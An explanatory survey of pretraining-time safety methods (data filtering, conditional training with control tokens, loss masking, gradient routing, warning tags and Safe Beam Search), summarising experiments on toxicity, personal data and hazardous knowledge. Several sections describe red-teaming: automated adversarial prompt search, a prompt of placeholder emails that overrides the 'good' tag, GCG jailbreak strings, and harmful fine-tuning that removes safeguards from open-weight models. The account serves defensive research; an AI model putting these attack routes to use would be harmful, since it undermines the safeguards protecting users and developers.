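# Filtering, tagging and conditional training on flagged pretraining text

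## What can be done with flagged training text

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Developers gather a very large body of text, called the corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model goes through the corpus and predicts each next token. Course slides from Vassar College (2025) call this self-supervised training. Nobody has to label the correct answers, because the next token is already in the text. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and is a much shorter round of training on examples the developers have chosen, such as polite conversations.

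The prediction takes the form of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Over a document of *n* tokens the losses add up to

$$L(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

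where θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The training program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss. It moves each weight a little the other way and goes on to the next batch of text.

Standard pretraining doesn't separate text that developers want the model to imitate from text that they don't. A model that trains on forum abuse gets better at producing it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, list falsehoods, offensive comments, private personal details and buggy code among the things that models pick up this way. Accurate text can be a problem too, if it explains how to make a weapon.

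Each token appears in the formula first as the target the model has to predict, and then as context for every later token in the document. A developer can intervene in either role, and most of the methods below affect only one.

### How a classifier flags text

Before pretraining, developers can run a classifier over the corpus. The classifier is usually a separate, much smaller model that scores each piece of text, typically between 0 and 1. The developers pick a threshold and flag any text that scores above it.

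The amount of text removed depends heavily on the threshold. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, scored a large web corpus called C4 for toxicity, such as profanity, insults and threats. A threshold of 0.95 removed 2% of the data, 0.5 removed 24%, and 0.3 removed 39%. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) explains that the score measures how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, so a text at 0.7 need not be any nastier than a text at 0.5. Lowering the threshold therefore removes more texts that the classifier is less sure about, which aren't necessarily milder.

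Classifiers also have to use little computation, since a corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep a model from learning biology that bears on weapons. For most of the training text, they deleted every document that contained two or more terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.42% of documents. For a later, smaller batch, they also tried having a small classifier review the documents that the keywords had caught, which reduced the share deleted from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training needed.

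O'Brien and colleagues flagged whole documents, Korbak and colleagues flagged mostly single sentences, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, flagged single tokens. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which learned some basic French from a few French phrases in its English training documents. If a model can learn from such small fragments, a document-level filter has to discard a lot of harmless text to catch them all.

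A small example will help to keep the methods apart. Take a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 20,000, or 2%, belong to the target domain: the subject or style that the developers want the model to lack or not to show. Suppose for now that the classifier is perfect and flags exactly those 20,000. (Real classifiers miss some target text, which is a false negative, and flag some harmless text, which is a false positive.)

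### Five treatments

The most obvious option is filtering, in which the developers delete the 20,000 flagged documents and train on the other 980,000. In experiments they usually make up for the deleted text, so that less training can't explain a weaker model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some of the remaining documents twice. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) instead drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool.

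Tagging keeps all 1,000,000 documents and marks the flagged ones. Korbak and colleagues put a control token, a special vocabulary item that means "good" or "bad", in front of each sentence according to its score. The loss does not change. Because the token is part of the context, the model learns one distribution of text that follows "good" and another that follows "bad". This is called conditional training. Developers then begin the trained model's prompt with the "good" token. Korbak and colleagues judged conditional training the best compromise among the five objectives they compared.

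Loss masking drops the terms for flagged tokens from the sum above. The model still reads those tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Masking an entire document would be the same as deleting it, since no terms would remain, so masking only makes sense in documents that mix flagged and harmless tokens, such as a local news story with two sentences about a disease. Rathi and Radford also tried a stricter version that replaces the flagged tokens with a placeholder, so that the model never reads them. They note that masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may build up some understanding of the flagged words from context. The placeholder prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

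Gradient routing lets flagged text change only certain weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of the network for the target domain, in one experiment about 3% of the units in each layer. On flagged text, they set the gradient to zero for every weight outside the reserved part. On text that was clearly harmless, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. Text of uncertain status updated all the weights. At the end of training, they set the reserved weights to zero to remove whatever was stored there.

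Developers can also reverse the training signal, so that training raises the model's loss on flagged text. Chen and colleagues mention this method, gradient ascent, as a way of making a finished model unlearn something. Korbak and colleagues tested a related method, unlikelihood, during pretraining. For a flagged token to which the model gives probability *p*, their objective maximizes log(1 − *p*). This term reaches its maximum of zero when *p* is zero, whereas the loss that gradient ascent increases has no upper limit.

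In the running example, the five treatments compare as follows.

| Treatment | What the model reads | What it is trained to predict | What stays in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove (filtering) | 980,000 unflagged documents | Every token in them | Nothing from the 20,000 flagged documents |
| Tag (conditional training) | All 1,000,000, with labels | Every token, flagged ones included | Knowledge of the target domain, learned together with its label |
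| Mask the loss | All 1,000,000, or a version with placeholders | Every token except the flagged ones | No practice at producing flagged text, perhaps some understanding from having read it |
| Route the gradient | All 1,000,000 | Every token, but flagged text changes only the reserved weights | Target knowledge in the reserved weights until deletion, and afterwards whatever leaked into the others |
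| Reverse the gradient | All 1,000,000 | Unflagged tokens as usual; on flagged tokens, anything but the actual next token | A low probability for flagged wording, with an uncertain amount of knowledge underneath |

### Behaviour and knowledge

The last column is the hard one to fill in, because a model's ordinary output doesn't reveal it. For example, two chat models might both never write insults, one because it was trained on a great deal of forum abuse under a "bad" tag and always runs with the "good" tag, and the other because its training corpus contained no insults. Both would reply civilly to a rude customer. But if they were shown a sneering comment and asked whether a moderator should delete it, the tagged model would have thousands of similar comments to draw on, while the filtered model would have none and might well miss the sneer. The two models have the same behaviour, meaning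 what they output under the prompts and settings of normal use, but different knowledge.

Experiments support this, though the differences are of degree. Longpre and colleagues found that the models trained on the most heavily filtered corpora generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it, even after fine-tuning on the identification task. When they removed books from a different corpus, where books were among the most toxic parts, toxic output fell by about 6% and recognition by only about 1%. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead added posts from the forum 4chan, up to a quarter of the corpus, while holding the amount of clean text fixed. Recognition improved steadily as the share of 4chan rose. The models became more toxic before any steering, but they also became easier to steer away from toxicity.

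However, a model can recognize a kind of text without knowing much about its subject. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of pretraining, then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to separate medical tokens from others. The probe worked nearly as well on the filtered models as on an unfiltered one. Their explanation is that the filtered models could tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which takes no medical knowledge. The filtered models did struggle to tell neurology from infectious disease. They think insults are harder for a filtered model to recognize than medical text, because the model has seen most of the words in an insult, though never used that way, so the insult doesn't look unfamiliar.

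The opposite error, concluding that a model lacks knowledge it has, is more worrying for a developer. Latent knowledge is information in the weights that does not show in normal use but that a tag, a clever prompt, a probe or a little fine-tuning can draw out. A change in a model's outputs is therefore weak evidence about what information its weights hold.

### Two different goals

Whether latent knowledge matters depends on the developers' goal. Some only want the model not to act on certain content. A company whose chatbot must not swear at customers, for example, would probably still prefer that it understand swearing. Tagging suits this goal, and Korbak and colleagues designed their method so that the model would learn from undesirable text without imitating it.

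Other developers want the model not to know the content at all. O'Brien and colleagues were concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, so a model that merely declined to discuss pathogens would have given little protection. Chen and colleagues object to conditional training because, in their view, it still teaches the model the harmful material and so leaves it open to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Filtering keeps the content only out of the model's weights, so the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

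Whether filtering is worth doing may also depend on the goal. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering worked well against scientific knowledge and poorly against toxicity. They conjecture that precise facts come from a small subset of documents, so deleting those documents removes the facts. A propensity, such as rudeness or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge, so a model can show it without the documents that a filter would catch. This conjecture fits the results so far.

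The clearest case of wanting ignorance is the human-blind design, a proposed AI system that works in a technical domain and is meant to have no model of human beings. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI (2020)* describes one version, STEM AI, which would train purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics while its developers used transparency tools to check that it was not thinking about anything else. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue for more research on systems without "human models", their term for anything a system learns about people's preferences, thinking or behaviour, partly because a system that models people accurately is close to one that can manipulate them. A system that understood people in detail would fail to meet this design's specification even if it never showed that understanding.

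## Conditional training with control tokens, and how it compared with filtering

Researchers used tags to steer a model's subject and style before anybody used them against unwanted text. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a language model with 1.63 billion parameters (another word for weights) at the software company Salesforce. Every sequence in the training text began with a control code that named its source, such as Wikipedia, product reviews or a particular forum on Reddit. The model therefore learned the probability of a text *x* given a code *c*:

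$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Here $x_i$ is the *i*-th token, $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it, and the product sign multiplies the probabilities of all *n* tokens. The loss is still the negative logarithm of this quantity.

After training, the user picks the code. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a weeping spider with the horror code, and about a satisfied customer's kitchen purchase with the reviews code. Keskar and colleagues also put web addresses at the start of some documents, and the model could then write text that matched the subject or date in an invented address.

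Most of these codes record a text's source rather than its quality. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) conditioned on quality instead, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards. They wrote out fixed records of past play, much of it poor, as sequences of the reward still to come, the situation and the action taken. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the actions. When they started a sequence with a high reward, the model produced actions of the kind that had led to high rewards in the records. In one illustration, the training data held only random walks on a graph, but the model found the shortest paths when they steered it towards the highest possible reward.

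They also tried the equivalent of filtering by training plain imitators on only the best-scoring 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. This worked as well or better where data was plentiful. On a simulated walking robot, the imitators scored between 78.8 and 80.9 and the decision transformer scored 74.0, where 100 is an expert's score. But a developer has to test each share in the environment to find the best one, and the decision transformer usually came close to the best imitator's score without that search.

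### Five objectives

Korbak and colleagues combined these two ideas in 2023, taking control tokens from the line of work that includes CTRL and using a score to choose the token for each piece of text. This was the founding experiment for tagging unwanted pretraining text, but it is now dated and was small. The models had 124 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as CTRL. The larger studies described below extended the method but did not repeat its comparison with filtering.

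They write a document *x* as a list of segments $x^1, \ldots, x^{|x|}$, where |*x*| is the number of segments. A segment is a sentence of prose or a line of code. Token *j* of segment *i* is $x^i_j$, and $x_{<ij}$ will stand here for everything in the document before that token. The probability that a model with weights θ gives is $\pi_\theta$. They maximize the logarithm of this probability, which comes to the same thing as minimizing the loss. Standard training is then

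$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \sum_{j=1}^{|x^i|} \log \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x_{<ij})$$

where $|x^i|$ is the number of tokens in segment *i*. The other objectives need a reward function *R*, an automatic scorer that gives a higher number to better text, and a threshold *t*. Filtering averages the reward over the whole document:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} R(x^i) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

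Korbak and colleagues deleted the low-scoring documents and repeated the remaining ones several times to keep the number of training tokens the same. Because the filter uses each document's average score, it can keep an insult in a long, civil document and remove a civil sentence in a mostly abusive thread.

Conditional training puts a control token $c^i$ in front of every segment:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conditional}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^{|x|}, x^{|x|})$$

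The token is "good" if $R(x^i) \geq t$ and "bad" otherwise. A forum post that reads "Thanks, that fixed it. You're still an idiot." would probably get "good" before its first sentence and "bad" before its second. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each segment worked substantially better than the earlier approach of putting one token in front of a whole document.

Unlikelihood treats good segments normally and applies the log(1 − *p*) term to every token in a bad one:

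$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlikelihood}}(x) = \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) > t} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) \leq t}\; \sum_{j=1}^{|x^i|} \log\left(1 - \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x_{<ij})\right)$$

The first sum is over the segments above the threshold, and the second is over the others. $x^{<i}$ means the segments before segment *i*, and α sets how much the pushing down counts.

Reward-weighted regression has no threshold. It trains on everything but gives better segments more weight:

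$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \, \exp\left(R(x^i)/\beta\right)$$

A smaller β makes the reward matter more. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues set β to 1, and *R* ran from −1 to 0, so a sentence scored as certainly toxic still kept exp(−1), or 37%, of its normal weight. For personal data they set β to 10, and a 100-character sentence containing one phone number kept 99.9%. So it isn't surprising that this method barely reduced unwanted text. Advantage-weighted regression, the last of the five alternatives to standard training, also did poorly. It starts from the same formula and subtracts the model's estimate of the reward.

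Conditional training and filtering look very different on paper, but in an ideal case they teach the same behaviour. Consider sentences one at a time and ignore their context. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{P(\text{good} \mid x)\, p(x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

The score determines the tag, so P(good | *x*) is 1 for every sentence above the threshold and 0 for every other sentence. Conditioning on the good tag therefore removes the bad sentences from the original distribution and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. If 2% of sentences are bad, every good sentence becomes 1/0.98 times as likely. A perfect sentence-level filter would leave the same distribution. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats alignment in general as this kind of conditioning, in which evidence about human preferences updates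 a pretrained model's predictions.

The weights still differ, since only the tagged model has learned what follows "bad".

### Scorers, thresholds and sampling

The study covered three tasks. For toxicity, the reward was minus the probability of toxicity given by Detoxify, a public classifier of toxic comments. For personal data, it was minus the number of detected items per character. For code, it was minus the number of PEP8 violations per character, where PEP8 is Python's official style guide.

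Korbak and colleagues tried several thresholds for each task and chose strict ones. On toxicity, a sentence was apparently tagged "good" only if Detoxify put the probability of toxicity below about 0.0006. On the other two tasks, a single detection was enough to tag a sentence "bad". The personal-data detector looked for email addresses and card numbers, but also for the names of people, places and organizations, so a sentence that mentioned Paris could count as bad. The filter for this task seems to have kept only documents with fewer than about one detection per 3,500 characters, which rules out most biography, news and history. This probably explains part of the damage that filtering did to general ability on that task.

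They left a random 1% of sentences untagged. They measured general ability by comparing their models with GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model whose text contains no control tokens. They conjectured that conditional training lowered measured ability because such text would be unfamiliar to a model trained only on tagged text. Leaving 1% of sentences untagged improved ability slightly and barely worsened behaviour.

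To generate text, they prompted the model with the start-of-document marker followed by "good". In the toxicity and personal-data tasks, they also set the probability of both control tokens to zero at every later step. The model learns to predict control tokens like any other tokens, so without this block it could produce "bad" before its second sentence and then write text to match. With the block, only the first sentence of a sample has a tag. For Python, they blocked only "bad", let the model write "good" before each new line, and removed the tokens afterwards. The low toxicity scores below reflect both the model and this sampling procedure.

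### Behaviour and general ability

All the models used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. Each was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the amount scaling research recommended for a model of that size. The toxicity and personal data experiments used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public corpus, and the Python experiments used 1.5 million code files from GitHub.

Korbak and colleagues measured behaviour by drawing 4,096 samples from each model and scoring them with the same scorer that had labelled the training text. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for standard training and 0.0011 for conditional training, about thirteen times lower. Scores for both the conditional and filtered models kept falling throughout training. This measure is less independent than it looks, because a model that had learned to fool the scorer would also do well on it.

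To measure general ability, they drew 4,096 texts from GPT-3 and averaged the logarithm of the ratio between the probability GPT-3 gave each text and the probability their own model gave it. This average estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A low value means that the small model writes like the large one. On the Python task they used a code model from OpenAI in place of GPT-3. They acknowledge that this measure favours standard training, because GPT-3 was trained that way.

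Measured on behaviour and divergence from the reference model, filtering did better than the introduction to Korbak and colleagues' paper suggests. It had the best or second-best behaviour on every task, and it beat conditional training on Python style. But it also diverged the most from the reference model on personal data and Python, which Korbak and colleagues count against it as a loss of capability. Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both measures on any of the three tasks.

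On HumanEval, which gives a model programming problems and runs the code it writes, filtering was the only alternative to match standard training when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Filtering, advantage-weighted regression and reward-weighted regression all equalled or beat conditional training on that test. The Python result is therefore somewhat suspect, because a model that could solve the problems but diverged from the reference model may have been writing tidier Python than the reference did. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a prose passage, conditional training was slightly more accurate than standard training, while filtering was less accurate.

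The remaining test of ability was GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on eight tasks and averaged the scores.

| Objective | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
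| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

An untrained network of the same size, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 53.4. The standard deviations for conditional training and filtering are about 0.5 to 0.9, so their 0.4 difference on toxicity may well be noise. The argument for tagging over filtering was that the model would learn something useful from the bad text, but that advantage hardly appears in this table.

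Filtering may hurt performance more in larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) covers models from 15 million to 7 billion parameters, trained for many steps on random samples of web text. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually outperformed those trained on the output of any of the five filters tested. Those filters selected for quality rather than removing harmful text, so the result applies only partly to harm filtering. It does fit the setup used by Korbak and colleagues, who also trained on a reduced set of documents several times, though their models were well below 330 million parameters.

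### Adversarial prompts

Samples drawn without a prompt reveal little about what a determined user could get a model to produce, so Korbak and colleagues automated red-teaming, the search for prompts that elicit bad replies. They scored each prompt in a starting pool by how bad the target model's replies were. They then picked four prompts, favouring the most effective, and had a larger model, InstructGPT, write twenty similar ones. They added the new prompts to the pool and ran this cycle ten times.

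After ten rounds, conditional training was still up to ten times better than standard training on toxicity and personal data. Filtering was similarly robust, while unlikelihood was the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal data. Against every method, each further round produced more effective prompts, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that models trained in any of these ways keep weaknesses that users can exploit through ordinary prompting.

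The averages also don't reflect some of the worst cases. On toxicity, the most effective prompt got an average score of 0.96 from the standard model and 0.16 from the conditional one. On personal data, the most effective prompt scored higher against the conditional model (0.058) than against the standard one (0.036). That prompt was a row of placeholder email addresses, which could apparently outweigh the "good" token in front of it. On Python, the worst case was also higher for the conditional model, 0.71 against 0.41, although scores on that task included violations in the prompt itself.

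### Tagging from the start, or only at the end

The usual practice is to pretrain normally and correct the model afterwards. To compare this with using another objective from the start, Korbak and colleagues took standard models that had finished half or 90% of pretraining and switched them to each of the other objectives for the remaining 1.66 billion or roughly 300 million tokens. On personal data, conditional training scored 0.0013 when used from the start, 0.0018 when introduced halfway, and 0.0023 when used only for the last tenth. The model tagged from the start was as leaky after ten rounds of red-teaming as a model tagged late was after one.

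Developers normally spend far less than 10% of the training budget on fine-tuning, so the comparison favoured late tagging in that respect. But the late models were also at a disadvantage because they had to learn two new vocabulary items. Both their behaviour and their ability got worse for the first 100 million tokens after the switch, about a third of the time available in the shorter run. The late models also saw less tagged text in total, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of tagging more.

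Rathi and Radford found the same pattern when they masked the loss on flagged tokens instead. In models of up to 521 million parameters, masking was less effective the later in training it began. They describe filtering only towards the end of training as exponentially worse than filtering throughout.

### Missing measurements

Korbak and colleagues measured only behaviour, through samples and adversarial prompts, and general ability. They did not measure knowledge of the target domain, such as whether the conditional models recognized an insult more reliably than the filtered ones. They also reported no samples drawn after the "bad" token, and did not measure how much fine-tuning each model would need before it produced abuse as fluently as a standard model.

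Korbak and colleagues claim that conditional training lets a model learn from the entire corpus. This follows from how the objective works, but their experiments did not test it directly. The closest evidence is the sentiment task in GLUE, where a grasp of hostile language might help. The conditional toxicity model scored 88.5 and the filtered one 87.2, with standard deviations of about 0.9. The difference is in the direction they would predict, but it is too small to be strong evidence.

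### Larger models and other kinds of tag

Google took up the idea within months for PaLM 2, a family of language models it released in 2023. Korbak and colleagues mention that PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining data. According to *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023), Google used scores from Perspective API, a public toxicity scorer, in training. If tagging a fraction is enough, much less text has to be scored, and the model still trains on plenty of untagged text.

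Other work replaced the two labels with descriptions. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, a note from the open-data group LAION, proposed putting readable tags and a short synopsis before each training example, much as fan-fiction sites label their stories. Despite the title, the models LAION released, with 3, 7 and 20 billion parameters, were existing models it had fine-tuned on tagged text, so they are examples of tagging late in training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) instead describes inserting a warning tag at random positions inside unsafe text.

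Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, returned to using web addresses, which already come with the data. Their method, MeCo, puts each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and uses plain documents for the last 10%. Unlike Korbak and colleagues, they calculated the loss only over the document, so the model gets the address as input but is never trained to predict it.

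Gao and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on models with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens. Averaged over ten benchmarks, standard training scored 55.7 and MeCo scored 56.7, the same as a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens. Training on only the 70% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest gave 56.0. A model trained with addresses on every document, with no final phase of plain text, scored 50.3 when tested without them. This supports the conjecture that led to leaving 1% of sentences untagged, which was that a model trained only on tagged text does badly without tags. Gao and colleagues ran each setting once, so small gaps between these scores mean little.

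In one variation, Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, so documents from the same site still shared a label but the label gave no hint of what the site was. The score stayed at 56.7. Tags apparently help by indicating which documents belong together, whatever the label. They offer two explanations, that the model learns to favour the more useful sources or that it builds a better-organized representation of the corpus, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

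They also repeated the toxicity measurement with the same number of samples and the same classifier. Starting from the Wikipedia address lowered toxicity in both the standard model and the MeCo model, and by more in the MeCo model, even though nobody had labelled any text as toxic. They then asked the MeCo model common-sense questions under different addresses, with no worked examples in the prompt. It scored 54.7 with no address, 53.6 with the address of the forum 4chan and 60.9 with that of a trivia site. The weights were the same each time, so a test score under one tag, or under none, can understate the model's ability.

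Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, took on the weakness that the row of email addresses exposed. They start from the way an ordinary model predicts its next token:

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_k P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far and } k) \times P(k \mid \text{text so far})$$

In this formula *k* is the kind of text, such as an encyclopedia article or a forum post. The model has to infer *k* from the text so far, so whoever writes that text controls the guess. If the model receives *k* as an input, the second factor drops out. A control token provides *k* this way, but it is in the same stream as the prompt. Castillo and colleagues instead processed the labels in a separate network, whose output the main network uses as it generates text. No information flows from the main network back to the label network, so a prompt cannot overwrite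 the labels directly.

They also replaced "good" and "bad" with 844 labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which a person can describe in words. Each stretch of about 256 tokens carried a list of features that were present and features that were absent. The largest model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 500 billion tokens in all, by repeating a dataset of 54 billion tokens.

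To test it, they steered models towards a concept and let an attacker add text to the prompt to remove that concept. In one attack, another model proposed and refined the added text. The new model kept 92% of its concept score, while two stronger open models of similar size, steered by prompting alone, kept 26% and 19%. A fairer comparison used a 400-million-parameter version and a conventional model of matched size, data and training recipe. On a scale from 0 to 2, the version with separate labels scored between 1.25 and 1.50 after the various input attacks, and the best conventional method scored 0.83 or lower.

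This is evidence that conditioning during pretraining can still work in models more than twenty times the size of Korbak's. But Castillo and colleagues trained no filtered model for comparison and measured steering towards chosen concepts, not the avoidance of harmful text, so it isn't a replication. Korbak and colleagues had argued that scoring a corpus takes little computation compared with training on it, whereas Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text for a pretraining run without repetition would take around half as much computation as the run. They also found that the protection applies only to manipulation through the input. When they directly altered the network's internal activity, the steering weakened about as much as it did under methods applied after training.

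## Warning tags the model learns to predict

In conditional training, the label comes before the text, and the developer supplies it whenever the model is in use. Developers can also scatter a warning token through unsafe text, so that the model learns to predict where the warnings appear and nobody needs to supply a label. While the model writes, the probability it gives to the warning token indicates how closely its own text resembles flagged text.

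Maini, Goyal and colleagues developed this method in *Safety Pretraining*. They used two classifiers to score each web text from 0 (suitable for any audience) to 5 (highly unsafe), and kept the higher score because they worried more about missing unsafe text than about flagging harmless text. They inserted the warning token at random positions in unsafe text, about 50 times per 1,000 tokens, and never in safe text.

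Since warnings fall at random in unsafe text and never occur in safe text, a model that predicts them as well as possible will give them a probability of roughly

$$P(\text{warning next} \mid \text{text so far}) \approx 0.05 \times P(\text{text is unsafe} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The model in effect learns to classify its own unfinished text. If the text so far looks 90% likely to be unsafe, the model gives the warning token a probability of about 0.045. Halfway through a cake recipe, that probability is close to zero. These examples assume that no warning has appeared yet, since the first one shows that the passage is unsafe.

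### Safe Beam Search

The warning probability changes nothing unless something acts on it. Maini and colleagues modified beam search, a way of generating text that keeps several partial texts, called beams, and extends them in parallel. Their version, Safe Beam Search, repeats these steps for each new token:

1. Take each beam and attach each of the *N* most likely next tokens in turn. Every result is a candidate.
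2. Add the logarithm of the new token's probability to the beam's running total.
3. Run the model on each candidate and read the probability that the next token would be the warning.
4. Drop the half of the candidates for which that probability is highest.
5. Rank the others by their running totals and keep the best *k* as the new beams.

When the text is long enough, the search returns the beam with the highest total. Suppose a model is continuing "My neighbour plays the drums at night, so I" with two beams and three extensions of each. The numbers are invented.

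| Candidate | Log probability | Probability of a warning next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| decided to threaten | −3.2 | 0.035 | Dropped in step 4 |
| went to the | −3.3 | 0.004 | Kept |
| decided to talk | −3.6 | 0.002 | Kept |
| went to his | −4.2 | 0.006 | Outranked in step 5 |
| decided to punch | −4.3 | 0.030 | Dropped in step 4 |
| went to smash | −5.6 | 0.040 | Dropped in step 4 |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "threaten" and "the".

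Step 4 compares the candidates only with each other, so it drops half of them even when all are harmless, and keeps the less harmful half when all are harmful. Step 3 adds computation because the model has to run on every candidate, not only on the beams that survive. The bigger limitation is that the protection depends on the developer controlling how the model generates text, because anyone with a copy of the weights can go back to ordinary sampling.

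### How much of the improvement comes from the tags

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on conversations, about a tenth of which showed refusals of harmful requests. All the models then refused almost every harmful request. Differences between them appeared after a further round of fine-tuning, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Earlier research had shown that even harmless fine-tuning makes models refuse harmful requests less often. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with.

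| Pretraining data | Attack success after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rephrased unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | about 8% |

To make the rephrased text, a language model rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 as podcasts, textbook chapters or conversations. For example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Documents scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. The moral education data consists of those dialogues rewritten as articles.

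Most of the drop in attack success, from 38.8% to 20.0%, came with the rewritten data, before tags were added. Attack success fell further to about 8% with the tags, but not all of that drop can be credited to tags in pretraining. The tagged models also saw some tagged examples during conversational fine-tuning, and the 8% figure appears to involve Safe Beam Search, while the other rows appear to use ordinary generation. Maini and colleagues also didn't report a model trained on raw web text with only tags added. They tried tagging 3%, 5% and 10% of positions and found that 5% worked best, but all of those models were also trained on the full set of rewritten data.

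The same problem affects their comparison of early and late tagging. The attack success rate was about 8% for a model with tags in pretraining and about 30% for a model with tags only in fine-tuning. But the late-tagged model had "standard pretraining", which seems to mean raw web text. If so, late tags reduced the rate from 38.8% to 30%, and early tags reduced it from 20.0% to 8%. Early tagging would still be better, but by much less than in the headline comparison.

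Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, criticize the random placement because a warning may come before the passage that makes a document unsafe, and then it isn't a judgement on anything the model has read. They instead split documents into segments of up to about 100 words and put a verdict after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. They put the end-of-text marker after an unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there and no special search is necessary.

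They also tested SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised its attack success rate above 75%, or above 60% with Safe Beam Search. The model they trained themselves stayed at 7% when the company running it mixed a few of the original training examples into the attacker's data and started each reply with the marker that opens a verdict. Without those two measures the rate was 79.5%, so verdicts offer little protection to a model whose weights are public.

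### When to introduce the warnings

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same architecture and the same rewritten and tagged data, and varied only when the interventions began. Three models trained on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of their 600 billion training tokens, then switched to the full set of interventions. A fourth model never switched, which makes it an ordinary filtered model.

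The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. Ordinary sampling here means drawing each token from the ten most likely ones.

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After conversational fine-tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | About 20%, with 0% also good | 0% |
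| Requests with an optimized jailbreak string | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

GCG, an automated search for characters that make a model comply when an attacker adds them to a request, produced the jailbreak strings in the last row. Right after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four under ordinary sampling.

Sam and colleagues suggest that Safe Beam Search needs a dependable association between the warning and unsafe text, and that a longer period of tagging strengthens that association. They guess that a model does better under ordinary sampling if it learns general language first. They didn't test either explanation. On harmless requests, models tagged earlier refused slightly more often under Safe Beam Search, but the answers they did give were more helpful.

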